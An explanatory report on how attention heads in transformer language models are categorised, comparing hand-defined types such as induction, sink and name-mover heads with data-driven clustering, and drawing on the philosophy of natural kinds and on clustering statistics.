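# Hand-defined categories and data-driven clusters of neural network components in mechanistic interpretability

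## What is being sorted into types, and what would make a type real?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a trained neural network does by studying the computations inside it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this is needed because engineers design how a model learns, but nobody specifies what it learns. Researchers therefore divide the trained network into components, which are any parts they study as units, and try to work out what each one contributes. Early studies did this for single neurons in image-recognition networks. Later work turned to language models, especially their attention heads, which carry information from one word to another.

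Researchers have named many components. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and attends to the word that followed it. A sink head puts most of its attention on the first word of the text, a local head attends mainly to nearby words, and a name-mover head copies a person's name from earlier in the sentence to the predicted next word. These names suggest that heads come in types, as animals come in species, but a name may reflect little more than what a researcher was looking for when they found the head.

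### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers or close relatives of them. A transformer receives a text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of its inner parts.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer takes the vector at every position, computes something from it and adds the result back to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

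A layer has two parts. The first consists of several attention heads working side by side, and only here does information move between positions. Each head does two things:

- It computes a score for each pair of positions, which says how strongly one should read from the other, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one for each reading position. The table of weights is the head's **attention pattern**. In models of the GPT kind, a position can read only from itself and from earlier positions.
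- It collects the vectors from the positions it reads, in proportion to the weights, transforms them, and adds the result to the residual stream at the reading position.

Let xᵢ be the vector at position i. The score for position i reading from position j is xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ. If Aᵢⱼ is the resulting weight, the head's output at i is the sum over j of Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ. The model learns the four W matrices in training. W_Q and W_K appear only in the score, and W_O and W_V only in the output, so the head splits into a **QK circuit**, which sets where it attends, and an **OV circuit**, which sets what it writes. This matters for sorting heads because two heads with the same attention pattern can write quite different things.

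Textbooks usually describe a layer's attention heads as concatenating their results and passing them through one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is mathematically equivalent to running each head alone and summing the outputs. Each head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. Two heads in one layer can therefore write to separate parts of the stream without interfering. These are decent reasons to treat a head as a unit.

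The second part of a layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. A **neuron** is a single number in the MLP's middle stage. The number depends on how well the incoming vector matches the neuron's input weights, and it determines how much of a fixed vector the neuron adds to the stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

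Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of both cats and cars. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons and is almost at right angles to the other concepts' directions.

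Researchers who accept this look for the directions instead, and call them **features**. The word has no settled definition. Bereska and Gavves reserve it for units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count any subspace of the network's internal representation as a feature, and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that researchers also use the word both for a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and for the thing inside the model that represents it. In this report, a learned feature is a direction inside the model that a sparse autoencoder finds. A sparse autoencoder is a second model trained to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.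 *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that the same activity can be decomposed into more than one set of features.

The architecture fixes the boundaries of neurons and heads, but that does not make them the right parts to study. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that networks do not naturally decompose into their architectural components, and cites evidence that heads are polysemantic too. Sorting heads into types may therefore be flawed from the start if one head does the work of several types.

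Researchers often use **ablation** to learn what a component contributes. They remove the component's output, or replace it with something neutral such as its average over many texts, then run the model again and compare the predictions. If the model continues repeated phrases much less accurately without a certain head, that head mattered for that behaviour, on those texts and under that form of removal. Joshi and colleagues insist that an ablation shows the effect of an edit on a chosen measure over a chosen set of prompts, not that the behaviour is located solely in the component or that the effect would hold elsewhere. They cite "What does this head do?" as a question that does not specify its real target.

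### Two ways of sorting

Most named attention heads got their names in a similar way. Researchers choose a task or a kind of input, find the heads that matter for it, and name those heads after the task or the pattern they show. This is an **imposed taxonomy**, because the categories are chosen before components are sorted into them. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe this process in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* and criticize it for producing an ever-growing dictionary of separate entries, with no account of how they relate to one another.

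*The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) applies preset tests to the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early and widely studied OpenAI model. It reports 11 previous-token heads, 16 induction heads and 3 "Bloom filter" heads, which check whether the current token has already occurred. No head belongs to two categories, but this is weak evidence that the types are separate, because 114 of the model's 144 heads have no label at all. The count of three Bloom filter heads was also reached after one head was reclassified.

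The alternative is **data-driven clustering**. Researchers measure how similar the components are, let an algorithm group them, and name the groups afterwards, if at all. *DeAR* (2026) does this with a model that handles both images and text, to avoid what it calls "subjective, pre-defined" categories. Its method generates a ranked list of descriptive phrases for each head. An algorithm then clusters the phrases without a preset number of clusters, and finds 12 groups, including location, animal and emotion. The method scores each head on how far it specialises in such concepts, and classes heads with middling scores as "mixed". It still depends on human decisions, such as describing heads by phrases and setting where "mixed" begins.

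A small invented example shows how the two procedures can give different results. For each of six heads, the table gives the average share of attention that goes to the preceding token, the first token of the text, and all other tokens.

| Head | Preceding token | First token | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
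| E | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Suppose a researcher decides in advance that a previous-token head is one whose value in the first column is at least 0.40. Heads A, B and C qualify, and D, E and F do not. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) uses the measure in that column, but the cut-off is invented for this example.

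The heads can also be compared without the definition, by adding up the differences between their whole rows, column by column. Head C differs from B by 0.38 + 0.44 + 0.06 = 0.88, but from D by only 0.22 + 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.44. An algorithm that repeatedly merges the groups with the smallest average difference until two remain puts C with D, E and F, so C changes type even though the head itself is the same.

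The algorithm's result does not show that the researcher's definition was wrong, because the clustering depends on a choice of what to measure, just as the definition depends on a choice of cutoff. Many analysts ignore attention to the first token because they think it often does little, and Cho and colleagues remove it when they plot a head's attention. If we remove it here and rescale the rest, C gives 0.91 of its attention to the preceding token, between A's 0.95 and B's 0.89, and its nearest neighbours become A and B.

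Disagreements of this kind occur in real models. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) sorted 20 heads from each of 17 models by fixed templates, one for repetition and one for novelty, and independently by clustering. The average overlap in membership was about 0.74 for each template, and the two methods picked exactly the same heads in only 4 of the 17 models. They agreed fairly well on the core of each group and much less on its edges. Both methods also started from the same attention profiles, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if one had used a different kind of measurement.

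### What a label promises

Such disagreements matter because researchers infer more from a label than the result of the test behind it. A researcher who reads that a head is an induction head will expect it to continue repeated sequences in ordinary prose as well as in the random strings used to identify it, and will expect to find similar heads in other models.

Trott explains that the second expectation needs a defence because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Head 1 of layer 3 may do different things in two models with the same architecture and training data. A list of head numbers therefore describes only one model, and any claim about models in general needs another sense in which two heads are "the same". Trott proposes five: the heads may perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, stand in the same relation to other components,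 or occupy a similar region of weight space. He considers induction heads promising candidates for a type that generalises because they do well on the first four. He cautions that an attention pattern is necessary but not sufficient to establish a head's function.

Naming clusters after finding them carries the same risk. Joshi and colleagues recall that in topic modelling, which groups words by how they occur together in documents, people gave meaning to arbitrary clusters by labelling them.

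### Natural kinds

Philosophers have long discussed a general form of this problem under the name "natural kinds". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a kind is natural if the grouping reflects the structure of the world rather than the interests and actions of human beings. The things grouped may themselves be artificial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* mentions synthetic chemical elements as candidates, and contrasts natural kinds with categories such as "footwear under $100". So there could be natural kinds of head even though people build neural networks. A category may be real or artificial whether a researcher defined it in advance or a clustering algorithm produced it.

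The oldest image for the idea comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates praises the skill of dividing things "where the natural joints are" rather than breaking them like a bad carver (Perseus Digital Library translation). A strict modern version holds that there can be no smooth transition from one natural kind to another. Chlorine atoms have 17 protons and argon atoms have 18, with no element in between. By this standard, a type of head is real only if there is a gap between it and other heads. Scores for how much each head in a model attends to the preceding token, for example, should fall into separate clumps. If they form a continuum instead, with heads like C at every point, then any boundary is the researcher's choice, however useful it may be.

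Few categories in biology would pass such a test, and the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a less strict one. On his view, a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of a shared cause. No single property is essential, and a kind can have borderline cases. The Internet Encyclopedia gives the example of sunflowers, which share a tall stem, broad rough leaves and a large flower head. Their common ancestry helps explain why.

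For induction heads, the cluster of properties might include the attention pattern, an OV circuit that copies the token it reads, a partner head in an earlier layer that attends to the preceding token, and a characteristic point in training when the heads appear. A plausible shared cause is the pressure to predict the next token in text that often repeats. Boyd's test requires several independent measurements and a reason why they agree. If many heads had the attention pattern but did not copy, the case for treating induction heads as a real type would weaken. Head C might still count as a previous-token head if its other properties matched those of A and B.

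Some names group attention heads purely by what they do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such groups functional kinds. Its examples are predators, which include both storks and rattlesnakes, and knives, which can be sharp stones or steel blades. Two name-mover heads could likewise do the same job through different internal mechanisms. Philosophers disagree about whether functional kinds are natural kinds. The question matters in practice because two heads that share only a job may behave differently when the input changes.

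In *Disorder* (Dupré, 2025), the philosopher of biology John Dupré restates a position he calls promiscuous realism, which holds that no single scheme is the correct one. Things can be divided into kinds in many ways, and the kinds may overlap and still all be real. "Classification is always relative to a purpose," he writes. To a carpenter, cedar is a wood that resists rot and repels moths, and the trees that supply it include a juniper and a cypress. A botanist separates those trees, and neither classification is a mistake. On this view, head C can belong to one type for a researcher who studies how models track word order, and to another for an engineer who wants to know which heads mostly attend to the first token.

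Williams and colleagues recommend a similar attitude to networks, and criticise the assumption that each has a single true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Dupré sets two conditions that keep pluralism from excusing every label for which some purpose can be found. A kind must reflect properties that its members really have, and membership should often help predict how a thing will behave. A label that sums up a head's score on one test, but does not help predict what the head does on any other text, would meet the first condition and fail the second.

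## How were the named types of attention head defined?

Researchers defined induction, name-mover, sink and local heads in different ways. They found induction heads by examining the weights of very small models, and name-mover heads by tracing how one model completes one kind of sentence. Sink and local heads are named only for where they attend. Because the tests differ, two heads with the same label can have passed different ones, and a single head can be given several labels.

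### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues introduced the name "induction head" in 2021 for heads they found in two-layer transformers without MLPs. The name refers to inductive reasoning: if B followed A earlier in the text, B is a good guess for what comes next when A appears again. For example, if a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again, and each word is one token, "Lovelace" is a good guess for the next token. These small models need two heads to make this prediction.

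1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each word to the word before it and copies what it finds. The vector at "Lovelace" now carries the information that "Ada" came before it.
2. A head in the second layer, working at the second "Ada", compares the current word with the information about preceding words at every earlier position. "Lovelace" matches, so the head attends there.
3. The same head's OV circuit copies "Lovelace", which raises that word's score as the next token.

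The second-layer head is the induction head. It cannot work alone, because an attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions, and without the first head the vector at "Lovelace" holds nothing about "Ada". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this by changing the architecture so that each position could mix in the information used for matching from the position before it. One-layer models normally gain little from a longer text, but with this change their predictions improved as the text went on.

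In the same paper, Olsson and colleagues replaced the definition, conceding that the earlier work was "a bit vague". That work had found behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and named the heads that had them, which is close to Boyd's idea of a kind. The earlier definition was of little use for large models because MLPs make the weights much harder to read. The new definition concerns only behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's score as the next prediction (copying). Random tokens prevent a head from succeeding by picking words that would be plausible anyway.

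*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measures prefix matching on a sequence of 100 random tokens repeated once. The score is the average attention from each token in the second half to the correct position. It can be calculated by hand for a shorter sequence, such as "lamp seven green river lamp seven green river", using the invented weights below.

| Reading position | Correct position | Weight on correct position | Weight on earlier copy of the same word |
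|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (lamp) | 2 (seven) | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 6 (seven) | 3 (green) | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 7 (green) | 4 (river) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 8 (river) | 5 (lamp) | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The induction score is (0.70 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.65. The last column gives a score of 0.10 for another type, the duplicate-token head, which attends to an earlier copy of the current word.

A head can score high without matching tokens. A head that always attended three positions back would score 1.00 on this sequence. In the test with 100 tokens, it would have to attend exactly 99 positions back, which is much less likely to happen by chance. Varying the length of the repeated block would distinguish such a head from one that matches tokens.

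The definition sets no minimum score. Olsson and colleagues say that their measurements form a continuum, although a clear subset of heads does far better than chance. One of their induction heads, which also translates between languages, scores 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Wang and colleagues use rankings instead. They identify two induction heads in GPT-2 small, 5.5 and 6.9 (head 5 of layer 5 and head 9 of layer 6, counting from zero). Both are among the five heads with the highest induction scores and the 20 that contribute most to the next token on repeated sequences.

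A researcher who worked on the GPT-2 study has since argued that many people confuse the two definitions. A typical account explains induction heads with the two-head mechanism, then adds that they may be responsible for most of a large model's ability to learn from its context. The explanation is based on heads whose weights researchers have worked out, but the claim about learning from context concerns heads that scored well on random tokens. The two-head mechanism is only the simplest way to produce the behaviour. A head might instead match several preceding words rather than one. Olsson and colleagues also report evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current word and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

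The same researcher doubts that random tokens reveal much about what a head does on ordinary text. Random sequences contain no grammar or meaning, so a head with a more complicated function may respond only to the one pattern left. The test may also miss heads that depend heavily on context. To look for such heads, he and his colleagues replaced the distant part of a head's input with text from an unrelated document and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads in GPT-2 small were sensitive to this change yet had low induction scores. Nobody had established what those heads do, so they may still perform some form of induction on natural text.

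The definitions agree where researchers can check both. In the small models without MLPs, Olsson and colleagues report that every induction head had the expected matching circuit and a copying OV circuit. Prefix matching also appeared abruptly, early in training, in all their models with more than one layer. This is decent evidence that induction heads are a real type in small models. In large models, it shows that some heads behave alike but not whether they use the same mechanism.

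### Sink heads

Sink heads put most of their attention on the first token. A head must always attend somewhere, and the first token is available even when no token is relevant. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) notes that researchers commonly interpret this pattern as a "no-op", meaning that the head does nothing. Others have treated it as a defect. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) cites papers from 2023 onward that report excessive attention to the first token or propose ways to reduce it.

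If "most" means more than half, the natural cutoff is 0.50. Head C in the earlier invented table would then be a sink head, although it also met the cutoff for a previous-token head.

The label also depends heavily on the text. Wang and colleagues call head 5.8 of GPT-2 small a "fuzzy" induction head because, in their test sentences, it attends to the position that an induction head should attend to. However, the weight on that position is less than 0.1, and the weight on the first token is higher. A researcher who looked only at average attention could reasonably classify head 5.8 as a sink head.

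More importantly, the definition doesn't cover the OV circuit. A head that attends to the first token is idle only if its output is negligible or has no later effect. Ye and colleagues gave Gemma-2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, sums with answers that were all one too high, such as 1+1=3, and traced which heads led it to continue the pattern. Some of the heads that directly affected the answer were in the last two layers and attended mainly to the current token and the marker that opens the text. Ye and colleagues call them consolidation heads and suppose that they gather information for the final prediction. Their effect may come entirely from their attention to the current token, but excluding them from the analysis as idle would still have left out part of the explanation.

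### Previous-token heads and other local heads

The previous-token head was named for its role in the induction mechanism, where it supplies information that the induction head needs. The usual test measures only how much a head attends to the previous token, not whether it plays that role. Wang and colleagues average this attention across positions, again on repeated random tokens, and report that heads 4.11 and 2.2 score highest in GPT-2 small. They had already found the same two heads by looking for heads that influence where the induction heads attend.

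Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the measurement in the same model, with these results for the top ten heads:

| Head | Previous-token score | Head | Previous-token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | 0.988 | 3.2 | 0.408 |
| 3.7 | 0.533 | 2.9 | 0.362 |
| 6.8 | 0.490 | 3.8 | 0.344 |
| 2.2 | 0.485 | 2.5 | 0.339 |
| 5.6 | 0.422 | 3.6 | 0.330 |

Head 4.11 scores far higher than the rest, whose scores decline gradually. A cutoff of 0.50 would give two previous-token heads, and 0.40 would give six. Yamagiwa and colleagues label all ten, so a head that gives a third of its attention to the preceding token gets the same label as one that gives it nearly all. Head 2.2 has also dropped from second place to fourth, possibly because the two studies drew their random tokens from different parts of the vocabulary.

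Other researchers use the name without computing this kind of average. Ye and colleagues call a group of heads in Gemma-2 previous-token heads because, in a list of sums, the heads attend from each answer to the preceding token, the equals sign. A head could do this reliably and still have a low average over a long random sequence.

"Local head" is a broader label and requires more decisions. Researchers have to choose how many positions back count as nearby, and whether attention to the current token counts. The second choice matters for heads like 0.3 in GPT-2 small, which gives 0.966 of its attention to its own position. Yamagiwa and colleagues put such heads in a separate class, which they call identity heads. The largest models in Olsson and colleagues' study contain local heads in another sense, because their designers restricted some heads to a fixed window of recent tokens. Those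 heads form a discrete type by construction, but heads that could attend anywhere and learned to attend nearby may not.

None of these scores measures what the head copies. For example, a head that attends to the preceding token but copies only its part of speech would not help an induction head find an exact match.

### Name-mover heads

Wang and colleagues named this type in 2022 while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to find it is to list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The researchers generated test sentences from 15 templates, 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects.

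Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The average gap between the two scores was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent accuracy in its own run of the task, using a stricter test in which the right name must be the model's actual next token.

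To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues developed a technique called **path patching**. In its simplest use, it measures how much one head contributes directly to the output:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record what every head writes.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and record this too.
3. Run the original sentence again with every head fixed at its first recording, except the head under test, which gets its second recording.
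4. Measure how far the gap between "Mary" and "John" has changed.

Holding the other heads fixed excludes any influence the tested head has through them. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in this way shrank the gap sharply. Replacing 10.7 and 11.10 widened it, so those two normally work against the right answer.

On average, the three helpful heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and the more they attended to a name, the more strongly their output favoured it. To test the OV circuit, Wang and colleagues passed the model's vector for a name through each head's OV matrix and checked whether the same name appeared among the five highest-scoring tokens. It did so more than 95 percent of the time for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

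A name mover therefore has to affect the answer, attend to the right place and copy what it reads, which are much stricter requirements than those for a sink head. The definition is also narrow because all the sentences have the same basic form and the copying test uses only names. It doesn't establish that these heads specialise in names, and Wang and colleagues saw most of them promote the next token in repeated random sequences.

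#### The backup heads

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they ablated all three name movers, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with unrelated names. But the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names fell by only 5 percent. Other heads, most of which had contributed little before, now copied the right name to the output.

The researchers called these **backup name-mover heads**. They kept eight with an effect of at least 2 percent, a cutoff they say they chose arbitrarily, and left out heads that already belonged to another group. Before the ablation, four of the eight behaved much like ordinary name movers, two attended equally to both names, one attended more to the first "John", and one attended to the second "John". The group is defined by how its heads respond to the ablation, and someone who sorted heads by their normal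 behaviour would probably not have put them together. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training, but they did not test this.

The backups also make it harder to tell from ablation what a head is for. Removing the name movers barely changes the answer, although path patching shows that they contribute most to it when the model is intact. A researcher who relied on ablation alone could easily conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

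The full explanation sorts 26 heads into seven groups, including the induction, previous-token and duplicate-token heads, which makes the circuit easier to understand. Run without the model's other heads, these 26 retain 87 percent of the original gap. Wang and colleagues then removed the same heads from this reduced model and from the full one to see whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the researchers removed one whole group at a time. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets of heads for which the results differed by as much as 3.09, close to the original gap of 3.56. Those sets mixed heads from several groups, so removing one group at a time had not revealed the largest differences.

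### The same heads under a different measure

Yamagiwa and colleagues needed labelled heads for their own work, which compares heads by how far their weights overlap. They began with Wang and colleagues' labels for GPT-2 small, then recomputed the scores for three types on 128 repeated random sequences. For induction heads the two sets of labels differ considerably:

| Head | Label in Wang and colleagues | Induction score in Yamagiwa and colleagues | Label in Yamagiwa and colleagues |
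|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | none | 0.936 | induction |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.927 | induction |
| 6.9 | induction | 0.925 | induction |
| 7.10 | none | 0.914 | induction |
| 7.2 | none | 0.849 | induction |
| 10.1 | backup name mover | 0.474 | backup name mover |
| 9.9 | name mover | 0.458 | name mover |
| 9.6 | name mover | 0.437 | name mover |
| 5.0 | none | 0.425 | induction |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | 0.367 | negative name mover |
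| 5.8 | fuzzy induction | below 0.367 | none |
| 5.9 | fuzzy induction | below 0.367 | none |

Only two of the original four induction heads keep the label when rescored on random tokens. Wang and colleagues had given it to the other two, 5.8 and 5.9, because they help complete sentences about Mary and John. Head 5.1 scores higher on random tokens than any other head, but Wang and colleagues did not need it to explain how the model completes those sentences. The original study therefore identified heads that do something like induction in one task, while the rescoring identified heads that do it on random tokens. Both results are valid, but the shared name makes them seem to conflict.

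The lower half of the table shows that a head's label also depended on the order of labelling. Yamagiwa and colleagues gave the induction label to any head in the top ten by induction score that had no label already. Head 5.0 was therefore labelled an induction head with a score of 0.425, while two name movers and a backup name mover with higher scores kept their existing labels. If Yamagiwa and colleagues had assigned the induction label first, several name movers would have received it. They acknowledge that many heads have several functions and that they assigned each to one class. Their example is head 10.7, which opposes the right name in Wang and colleagues' task and also scores highly for induction.

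The scores have a gap between 0.849 and 0.474, with five heads above it. A researcher could place the boundary there, which would be better justified than a top-ten rule. But it would still describe one model on one kind of input, and the preset tests in *The Anxiety of Influence* gave 16 induction heads instead of five.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also replaced one duplicate-token head, 0.10, with head 0.5, which has the highest score on random tokens at 0.703. Wang and colleagues had included head 0.10 because it attends from the second "John" to the first in their sentences. They also observed that it does this when the repeated word is a name and otherwise attends strongly to the current word. Random tokens are rarely names, so the head scores poorly on them. Head 0.10 may well detect repeated names, and a test that treats all tokens alike has little chance of finding such a head.

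Labels are also repeated without the tests behind them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes this circuit and names heads 5.8 and 6.9 as the "canonical" induction heads of GPT-2 small, although Wang and colleagues had called head 5.8 fuzzy from the start.

### Four stages of thought

As the number of named heads grew, researchers tried to organise them. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, survey the literature and sort the heads it describes into four stages, which they say they distilled from human thought:

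- **Knowledge recalling** retrieves what the model learned in training. A "memory head" belongs here.
- **In-context identification** picks out the structure, grammar and meaning of the text. This stage includes previous-token and duplicate-token heads, as well as heads that attend to rare words or join the pieces of a split word.
- **Latent reasoning** combines the information and draws conclusions.
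- **Expression preparation** turns the result into words.

The survey is useful as an index because it lists together heads that different research groups found on different tasks. The case for its stages is much weaker, because Zheng and colleagues support them with studies of the human brain, such as work on the role of the hippocampus in memory, and extend them to attention heads by analogy. Evidence that people recall facts and parse sentences does not show that a transformer's heads divide into the same stages.

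Some placements also look debatable. The survey files the "constant head" under knowledge recalling, but this head spreads its attention evenly over the options in a multiple-choice question. Those options are part of the text, so in-context identification seems to suit it at least as well. Zheng and colleagues note that most known heads fall into the two middle stages, and attribute this to interpretability research having concentrated on how models use context. If so, the size of each category partly reflects what people have studied.

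The circuit in GPT-2 small offers some support for a rough sequence. The duplicate-token and previous-token heads that detect the repeated name are in layers 0 to 4, the induction heads are in layers 5 and 6, and the name movers that produce the answer are in layers 9 and 10. But this is only weak evidence for the four stages in particular, because Zheng and colleagues allow them to occur in any order and to repeat, so almost any arrangement of layers would fit. The stages would be better supported if heads from the same stage resembled one another more than heads from different stages, with resemblance measured independently of the stages, such as by the heads' weights or the effects of removing them.

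## How can one tell a real group from one the method made?

A clustering algorithm will divide almost any set of heads into groups, even heads that vary smoothly, and researchers make several decisions before it produces any groups. Both facts weaken clustering's apparent advantage over the four stages, that it groups heads by measured resemblance instead of analogy.

### From measurements to named groups

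In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and Li (2020) followed the usual five steps to cluster the 384 attention heads of BERT-large, a Google language model that can use the text on both sides of each token.

1. Choose the measurements. Guan and colleagues described each head by 21 numbers, averaged over 1,000 samples from a question-answering dataset. These record how much the head attends to the current token, to commas, full stops and two kinds of marker token, and to 16 bands of distance. Nothing in the list concerns what the head writes.
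2. Choose a distance. The k-means algorithm they used relies on straight-line distance. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* uses 1 − r instead, where r is the correlation between two heads' attention profiles. The profiles (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) are 0.37 apart in a straight line, but their correlation distance is zero because they have the same shape.
3. Reduce the number of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most and discards the others. Two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, draw a map, usually flat, that tries to keep near neighbours together. Researchers must set roughly how many neighbours count. Guan and colleagues drew a t-SNE map and saw four clusters.
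4. Choose an algorithm and its settings. Because of the map, they told k-means to find four groups.
5. Name the groups. They chose "dense", "diagonal", "vertical" and "dense and vertical", after the look of the attention patterns. They also got stable results with three or five groups, but kept four because people could interpret them.

The last step therefore influenced the fourth. Nobody defined the types in advance, but the number of types depended partly on what the researchers could name.

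The algorithms also define a group differently. **K-means** places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The objective is to minimise the total squared distance between points and their centres. **Hierarchical clustering** repeatedly merges the closest groups, as with the six heads in the earlier invented table. Researchers choose how to measure closeness between groups and when to stop merging. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* uses the average distance between members and stops at 0.50, so two heads in the same group can still have a correlation below 0.50. **HDBSCAN** finds dense regions separated by sparser ones and leaves isolated points unassigned. It requires a minimum group size but not the number of groups. With a minimum of five, it could never report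 GPT-2 small's three name movers as a group of their own.

### Groups from evenly spread points

K-means always returns the number of groups requested, even when the data has no gaps. Suppose 12 heads score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12 on some measure. The best k-means solution for two groups is 1–6 and 7–12, for three it is 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12, and for four it is 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12.

The size of the error does not reveal the problem. Total squared error falls from 143 with one group to 35 with two, 15 with three and 8 with four. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) describe the common advice to look for an "elbow", the point after which extra groups reduce the error much less. *Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, 2018) sets out a version in which the best number of groups, k, is the one with the largest ratio of the error for k − 1 groups to the error for k. Here the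 ratios are 4.1 for two groups, 2.3 for three and 1.9 for four, so the rule recommends two. The rule could not have recommended one group, because it excludes that answer as trivial.

The **silhouette** measures how well each point fits its group. Let a be the point's average distance to the other members of its own group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The silhouette is

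(b − a) / max(a, b).

The silhouette score ranges from −1 to 1, and researchers usually report the average over all points. Moving the upper six heads from 7–12 to 21–26 would give a strong grouping.

| Positions | a for the head at 6 | b for the head at 6 | Its silhouette | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 and 7–12 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 1–6 and 21–26 | 3.0 | 17.5 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

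The head at the boundary correctly has a low score in the first row, but the average of 0.57 looks fairly good even though there is no gap between the points. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) notes that the silhouette can also be poor for data that do contain clusters. This can happen with long, curved groups, because members at opposite ends are far apart.

A fairer approach is to ask what the same procedure would produce if there were no groups. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed the **gap statistic** for this. If W_k is the error with k groups, then

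Gap(k) = average of log W_k in the reference data − log W_k in the real data.

The reference data are usually random points spread evenly over the same range. A large gap means that dividing the real data into k groups reduces the error more than dividing the random points does. For the 12 evenly spaced heads, the error falls about as fast as it does for the random points, so the statistic doesn't support dividing them.

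The gap statistic's result depends on the reference data, however. If two measurements rise together, the heads might be spread evenly along the diagonal of a square. Cutting the diagonal in half reduces the error by a factor of 4, while the best cut through an evenly filled square reduces it by a factor of only 1.6. The gap statistic would therefore favour splitting the heads into two groups even though they form a continuum. Rotating the reference box to follow the diagonal fixes this case, but the problem returns if the heads lie along a curve.

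### Two groups can have one peak

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a smooth spread of scores that there are no types. In *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002) examine the standard classroom example that the heights of men and women together form two peaks. They prove that combining two bell curves with equal shares and the same standard deviation produces two peaks only if the means are more than two standard deviations apart.

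A bell curve bends downwards, like a dome, within one standard deviation of its mean, and upwards, like a bowl, further out. If two bell curves of the same height and width have means more than two standard deviations apart, both bend upwards at the midpoint between the means, so their sum has a low point there. If the means are closer than that, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint, and their sum has its only peak there.

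In the American survey data that Schilling and colleagues use, men in their twenties average 69.3 inches tall and women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75. The means are 5.2 inches apart, but they would have to be about 6.1 inches apart to produce two peaks. The combined distribution of heights therefore has a single peak, although it contains two groups that differ in many other ways. Even if the means were three standard deviations apart, the curve would dip only 36 percent below its peaks.

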